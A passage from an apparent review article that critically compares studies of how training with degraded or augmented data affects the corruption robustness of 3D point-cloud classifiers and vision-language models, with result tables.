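For that, Chowdhury and colleagues used ModelNet40-C, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues had designed independently in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022). It has five versions of each of 15 types of corruption, including noise, missing regions, stray background points and bent shapes.

The augmentation-only control used the same three transformations to make ordinary training examples, without the new loss. It rotated 32% of the training views, added noise to 32%, occluded 4% and left 32% unchanged. This mixture and the total number of views matched those used with the loss. The table gives average accuracy over the ten architectures after ordinary training, then the change under each of the other two regimes.

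| Corruption | Ordinary training | With the loss | Augmentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with LiDAR scan lines | 36.4 | +13.4 | +17.0 |
| Occlusion | 43.4 | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Stray background points | 29.9 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Rotation by up to 15 degrees | 82.0 | −1.3 | −5.4 |
| Shear | 79.4 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| Three kinds of distortion | 78.8 to 79.0 | −1.1 to −0.7 | −5.8 to −5.5 |
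| All 15 types | 72.1 | +1.9 | 0.0 |

The degraded copies explain the large gains on occlusion, since training on them without the loss produced slightly larger gains. The loss helped by limiting the harm on rotation, shear and distortion. On these, networks trained with augmentation alone scored 5.4 to 5.8 points worse than with ordinary training, while those trained with the loss stayed within 1.3 points of it.

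The augmentation-only networks may have done worse because they had to classify objects in every orientation, whereas the classification term in the new loss used only the usual, more upright views. That can't be the whole explanation, because VN-DGCNN, whose embedding doesn't change with rotation, also did worse with augmentation alone. Training length may also have differed. If the batch size stayed the same, matching the number of views gave the augmentation-only networks about three times as many parameter updates.

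### How far the gains transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles a training transformation and the network initially handled it badly. The first condition fits the narrow transfer seen earlier for images, but the second is based on few cases, since only one clearly new corruption, stray background points, had very low starting accuracy. They also count impulse noise as new, although the networks trained on Gaussian noise. Accuracy on impulse noise rose by 5.8 points, the third-largest gain.

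Taghanaki and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training on all but one of their six transformations. When rotation was left out, no standard network exceeded 14.1% on rotated objects. When noise was left out, one version of PointNet++ rose from 5.7% to 50.9% on noisy objects, while PointNet fell from 74.7% to 72.6%. They call the effect of augmentation on unseen transformations very small, which is true for rotation but not for PointNet++ on noise.

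The largest gains on ModelNet40-C are also for damage similar to that used in training. Its occlusions come from tracing rays onto the original CAD surfaces, while the training occlusions came from removing hidden points directly, but both methods leave out the hidden surface. Sun and colleagues allow training on similar corruptions if researchers disclose it, as Chowdhury and colleagues do. A rival benchmark, in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), forbids such training.

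The benchmark doesn't measure how the occlusion gains vary with severity either. Chowdhury and colleagues report stable gains across five severities, but for both kinds of occlusion these are five viewing angles, which Sun and colleagues used because they found severity hard to quantify. The stable gains therefore show that the benefit doesn't depend much on viewing angle.

### The architectures one by one

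The averages conceal large differences between architectures. The next table gives mean accuracy over all 15 corruptions.

| Architecture | Ordinary training | Augmentation only | With the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 66.3 | 69.0 | 76.6 |
| PointNet++ | 75.6 | 84.6 | 80.1 |
| DGCNN | 80.6 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| PointMLP | 76.2 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| PointTransformer | 77.8 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| RIConv | 73.2 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
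| RIConv++ | 77.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| RISurConv | 69.1 | 52.9 | 60.9 |
| VN-PointNet | 60.1 | 65.6 | 60.1 |
| VN-DGCNN | 64.6 | 56.1 | 60.6 |

RISurConv's training failed under both regimes, so the new loss can't be the only cause. RISurConv also distorts the averages. Without it, augmentation alone improves mean accuracy by 1.8 points instead of zero, and the new loss improves it by 3.0. This reduces the loss's advantage over augmentation alone from 1.9 points to 1.2.

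PointNet++ trained with augmentation alone scored 84.6, the highest in the table. But each augmentation-only figure comes from a single run, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that PointNet++'s score with the loss had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across three seeds. The 4.5-point difference between its two regimes may therefore be partly due to chance.

Averaged over the three seeds available for the other two regimes, the loss raised PointNet++ from 77.3 to 82.3 and RIConv++ from 79.0 to 82.1. RIConv++, the invariant design, went from leading by 1.7 points to trailing by 0.2. The best standard and invariant designs ended up level, but the interaction of −1.9 has a standard error of about 2.3, so the data can't show whether training narrowed the gap between them.

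The tie between PointNet++ and RIConv++ may not hold for other objects. The study used ten of ModelNet40's 40 categories and left out shapes such as bottles and vases, which look the same when turned about their axis. Chowdhury and colleagues also retrained the two architectures on ten other categories, with one seed. PointNet++ rose from 58.8 to 61.1 and RIConv++ from 70.0 to 75.1. They interpret this as support for their main comparison because the loss helped both designs again. But RIConv++ led by 14.0 points after the same training, which contradicts the claim that the two designs are equally robust. They didn't test PointMLP, the other leading standard design, which might have done better than PointNet++ on these categories.

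In Sun and colleagues' own experiments on the full set of categories, training changed which of two standard designs had the lower error rate on corrupted objects. After ordinary training, PointNet++ had an error rate of 23.6% and PCT, a transformer, had 25.5%. When the researchers trained both designs on mixtures of points from two objects, which resemble noisy scans, PCT's error fell to 16.3% and PointNet++'s to 19.1%.

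### What exact invariance still offers

Rotations in ModelNet40-C stop at 15 degrees, so the tie there doesn't cover the larger rotations that invariant designs are meant to handle. The rotated copies in the new loss covered every orientation, yet DGCNN recognised only 70% of objects turned by 120 degrees.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore retrained the five standard networks with the loss, and rotated the ordinary training examples much more widely. They then rotated 300 test objects through a full circle in 10-degree steps, around four kinds of axis. RIConv++, trained with the loss, stayed between 90.7% and 94.7%. On average, PointMLP trailed it by 3.7 points and PointNet++ by 10.4, and PointMLP's gap never exceeded 6.7 points. These gaps barely changed with the angle, and PointNet++ already trailed by 10.3 points with no rotation.

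Wider rotation thus made the standard networks' accuracy nearly independent of orientation, but lowered it overall. DGCNN's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7% on clean objects and from 87.3% to 72.0% under the strongest noise. For objects that stay roughly upright, wider rotation would bring little benefit to offset this loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues also report that PointNet++ did equally well at angles between the steps of the wider augmentation, and take this as evidence that it generalises to untrained angles. However, the loss used rotated copies drawn from all possible orientations, so those angles were not really new.

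Each of the two vector-neuron networks had exactly the same accuracy at every angle. This guarantee is valuable for objects that can appear in any orientation, but it doesn't make a network more accurate. On average, VN-PointNet scored 5.4 points below RIConv++ and also below PointMLP, which has no such guarantee.

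## Large vision-language models: tests when full retraining costs too much

Chowdhury and colleagues could train each of ten architectures in three ways because point-cloud classifiers are small. Large vision-language models, which generate text answers from images and text, take far more compute to train. Developers usually connect a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model, then train the combination on images paired with questions and answers. A full two-by-two comparison would require doing all of that four times.

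Even repeating only the last stage of training can require too much computing power. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) compared released models that differ in their final training. They acknowledge that retraining one model with each method on matched data would isolate the method's effect, but they lacked the computing power. According to *RobustVisRAG* (2026), updating all of a model's parameters on degraded inputs helps with such inputs but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities.

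A released model can't serve as the clean-only control, whatever the experimenter's budget. Developers often keep their training data secret, and web data already contain degraded images and misspelled text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because these appear often in their training data. An experimenter can train a released model on more degraded examples but can't remove the ones already in its training data.

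Researchers have instead trained smaller models from scratch on data they control, or kept a released model and varied only its final training.

### CLIP and a classifier trained on the same images

CLIP learns by matching images to their captions. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy, but CLIP lost only 6. CLIP differed from those classifiers in several ways, including its 400 million training images, their source, the use of captions instead of class labels, and the loss function. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested these differences separately as possible explanations for CLIP's smaller drop.

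They measured effective robustness, which corrects for the fact that better classifiers usually do better on every test:

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

Here β gives the accuracy expected on the new test from an ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. If such models score 75% on ImageNet and 63% on the new test, a model that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

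In their first experiment, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained CLIP on the images with this text, and trained CLIP's image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Comparing raw scores on the new tests would have been misleading, because the classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet and CLIP only 31.5%. When the comparison accounted for ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the new tests. Starting with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised CLIP's accuracy but not its effective robustness.

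Neither kind of model was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. This suggested that the images mattered more than the captions. The second experiment used YFCC-15M, a more varied set of 14.8 million Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained on these images without text and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new tests. CLIP, with the same type of transformer and all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

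Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the variety of its training images. Their design is a good template for studies of degradation, because it holds the images fixed while changing the method and then changes the images. But they tested on sketches, artworks and objects seen from unusual angles, and deliberately left out artificial noise and blur, so their result does not cover degradation. The second experiment would also need changes before it could be used to study blur, because its text-free encoder learned by matching differently augmented copies of each image and so had more training on altered images than CLIP.

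### Eleven ways to adapt one model

Starting every run from the same pretrained model takes less compute than full retraining. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 ways of adapting a model to new tasks. One is full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. Another inserts small trainable networks called adapters and freezes most of the other parameters. Most of the paper's results come from CLIP-BART, which joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model BART.

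They tested the adapted models with 96 visual corruptions (19 types at five severities, plus a blank image) and 87 textual ones, such as typing errors, dropped words and back-translation. The adaptation data had no added corruption, so all of these corruptions were new relative to the models' final stage of training.

The main measure is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps at the highest corruption severity. The table shows this share for three tasks that involve questions or statements about images. It also shows accuracy under corruption, which is the share multiplied by clean accuracy.

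| Task and damaged input | Full fine-tuning, share kept | Single adapter, share kept | Full fine-tuning, accuracy | Single adapter, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, image | 84.9% | 85.8% | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| VQAv2, text | 73.7% | 77.6% | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| GQA, image | 89.2% | 82.5% | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| GQA, text | 66.9% | 67.5% | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| NLVR2, image | 90.3% | 90.0% | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| NLVR2, text | 87.1% | 88.5% | 63.6 | 65.4 |

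The adapter keeps a larger share of its clean performance in four of the six rows but has higher accuracy in only three. Chen and colleagues are right that no method is best everywhere. Their finding that more adaptation data can reduce robustness needs more caution, because they measure robustness as the share kept, which can fall even when a model improves on both clean and corrupted inputs.

The models kept more than half of their accuracy on all three tasks when the image was replaced with a blank one. A high score on corrupted images can therefore come partly from questions that the model can answer without the image. The study compares ways of adapting a model to clean data, so it does not estimate how much training on degraded examples would help.

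### Retraining on reworded questions

Stewart, Horawalavithana and colleagues (2025), in *Surprisingly Fragile*, did vary the training examples. They used two released models, OFASys and Unified-IO 2, which answer questions about images, speech and video. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each question, many of them awkward, such as "what is the person's clutch?" for "What is the person holding?"

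Stewart and colleagues retrained only the decoder, the part that writes the answer. They trained one version on the original questions and others on three paraphrases of each question. The table gives BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for paraphrases of questions that were not in the training set. The last column uses randomly chosen paraphrases.

| Model and input | No retraining | Original questions | Paraphrases |
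|---|---|---|---|
| OFASys, images | 38.3 | 45.7 | 69.1 |
| Unified-IO 2, images | 34.7 | 37.5 | 65.0 |
| OFASys, speech | 4.5 | 11.9 | 40.9 |
| Unified-IO 2, speech | 1.4 | 4.3 | 23.1 |
| OFASys, video | 0.4 | 2.4 | 38.3 |
| Unified-IO 2, video | 0.6 | 13.9 | 44.0 |

The middle column is the important control, because retraining on the original questions also teaches a model the task. On images, that retraining accounts for 7.4 of OFASys's 30.8-point gain, and the paraphrases account for the other 23.4. Using three paraphrases also triples the number of training examples, so Stewart and colleagues tried repeating each original question three times, which gave substantially worse results than paraphrasing. Choosing paraphrases by their similarity to the question or the image made little difference.

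Some of the gain on video probably comes from the form of the answers, because the correct answers are full sentences and BLEU scores short replies low. For example, when asked a reworded question about how a girl combed her hair, the OFASys version trained on the original questions answered only "dry".

Models trained on random paraphrases also scored lower on the original image questions than models trained on the originals. OFASys scored 61.9 instead of 71.0, and Unified-IO 2 scored 71.3 instead of 74.0.

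The test questions were new, but the same language model had paraphrased both them and the training questions, using the same instruction. Stewart and colleagues also had paraphrases from two other sources, including translation into Russian and back, but used them to test the models before retraining. The scores in the table therefore measure robustness to the kind of rewording used in training.

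### Fine-tuning with and without degraded images

Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, come closest to a matched test on new corruptions. During training, they damage the image features after the encoder has produced them. They replace some features with a learned placeholder and mix others with noise:

z̃ = (1 − τ)z + τε,

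where z is the original feature vector, ε is random noise and τ sets the strength. An extra loss trains the model to recover the clean features. The extra parts are switched off after training, so the finished model has the same structure as its ordinary counterpart.

The tests damage the images themselves with noise, blur, weather effects and digital corruptions. Under both moderate and severe corruption, the models with denoising training were more accurate than their counterparts without it and lost less of their clean accuracy. Most of these corruptions are unlike the training damage, so the result is good evidence that training can improve robustness to new damage within one architecture. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the damaged features from that of the extra losses.

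*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) has a better-controlled training comparison but a less relevant test. It uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,100 geometry problems. The model writes 12 answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the proposed method, six of the answers come from a noisy copy of the diagram, while the control uses the same problems but takes all 12 answers from the clean diagram.

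The noisy copies raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points on five other benchmarks, for example from 50.8% to 53.2% on MathVerse. With a 32-billion-parameter model and the same problems, the gains were between 0 and 1.2 points. These benchmarks contain new questions but no added corruption, so they measure general accuracy, not robustness to damage.

Another experiment with Qwen2.5-VL, in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), did test damaged inputs. Reinforcement learning on corrupted geometry problems had no clear advantage over the same training on clean ones, even when the test corruption matched the training corruption. Both versions improved on corrupted inputs during training, perhaps mostly because of better reasoning, which either kind of training can provide. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal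 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on corrupted images, paired with clean ones, but draws its training and test corruptions from the same eight types.

*Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on images with 16 types of damage. The training answers identify the damage, describe its effect and then reason about what the undamaged image would show. The original model scored 0.485 on R-Bench, a separate benchmark of realistic damage with scores from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on the degraded images without the reasoning steps lowered the score to 0.447, while the full method raised it to 0.502.

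This last version is an augmentation-only control, and its result is evidence that the reasoning steps help. But it doesn't show that training on degraded images is harmful, because no version was fine-tuned on the clean originals. About three quarters of the drop comes from image captioning, while scores on open questions barely changed. The training set contained only questions and answers, so the model may simply have become worse at writing captions.

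Robust-R1's advantage on other benchmarks also depends little on image damage. On MMMB, a set of multiple-choice questions, it beat the original model by 0.8 points on clean images and 0.9 under the strongest damage. On RealWorldQA, the leads were 2.5 and 2.6. On MMStar, its lead shrank from 2.1 to 0.9.

The same group's next system, *Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows why rankings of finished systems are hard to interpret. It restores the damaged image, then answers from both the damaged and restored versions. It scored 0.740 on R-Bench, 0.238 more than Robust-R1. However, it started from a different model, BAGEL, which scored 0.577 without this training, 0.092 more than Robust-R1's starting model.

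The comparison with BAGEL itself is fairer. Robust-U1 gained 0.163 over BAGEL, and a version that reasoned without the restored image kept about half of this gain. Captioning accounts for 71% of the full gain, and captions improved slightly more under mild damage than under severe damage, so much of the gain may reflect a change in writing style. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of robustness because the gain there rose from 0.02 under mild damage to 0.10 under severe damage.

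### Opposite effects within one architecture

Chung and colleagues tested how reliably models solve geometry problems when the diagram changes but the answer doesn't. They altered the diagrams of 926 problems by adding lines or shapes, flipping or rotating the diagram, renaming points, or placing a second diagram alongside. They measured consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem. Some changes add clutter, but most don't reduce image quality, so the test measures a kind of robustness related to robustness against degradation.

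All the models in the table started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Additional training | Released model | Consistency | Accuracy on basic diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, with images | R1-OneVision | 24.0 | 29.8 |
| Supervised, with images | Vision-R1 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | VL-Rethinker | 37.3 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | R1-ShareVL | 41.3 | 35.4 |
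| Supervised, text only | Revisual-R1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Supervised, text only | OVR | 42.9 | 38.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with images lowered consistency by 7 to 10 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 6 to 10. Supervised fine-tuning on text alone also raised consistency, so supervised training doesn't by itself explain the drop. Chung and colleagues suspect that the models fine-tuned with images overfitted to familiar diagrams.

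The four supervised models in the table have later versions with added reinforcement learning, which were more consistent in all four cases. R1-OneVision's consistency, for example, rose from 24.0 to 28.5. These before-and-after pairs are better evidence than comparisons between different teams' models, whose data and settings differ. Consistency also depends partly on accuracy, because correct answers always agree. To stop Vision-R1 from repeating itself endlessly, Chung and colleagues had to let it choose its words partly at random, which can also lower consistency.

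### Why these controls cannot rank architectures

A well-controlled fine-tuning study estimates the effect of adding degraded examples to one pretrained model's training, Y(B,D) − Y(B,C), where C now means only that the experimenters added no degradation. It can show that certain examples make that model more robust, and whether the benefit extends to types of degradation absent from the fine-tuning data. A small effect is harder to interpret, because pretraining may already have included many similar degraded examples.

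Testing two released models can cover all four combinations of model and training data without isolating the effect of architecture. On paraphrased image questions, OFASys scored 8.2 points higher than Unified-IO 2 after training on original questions and 4.1 points higher after training on paraphrases. The size of the lead therefore varied with the training questions, but the models also differ in size and pretraining, and either could explain this variation.

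Training can have a large effect on consistency, as Chung and colleagues' figures show. Models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including those given later reinforcement learning, score from 21.1 to 49.9. GLM-4.1V, a separately developed model with 9 billion parameters, scored 39.7 before its own reinforcement learning and 62.8 after it. Its earlier score is 8.7 points above the original Qwen model's but 10.2 below that of the best Qwen derivative, so which design appears better depends on which versions are compared.
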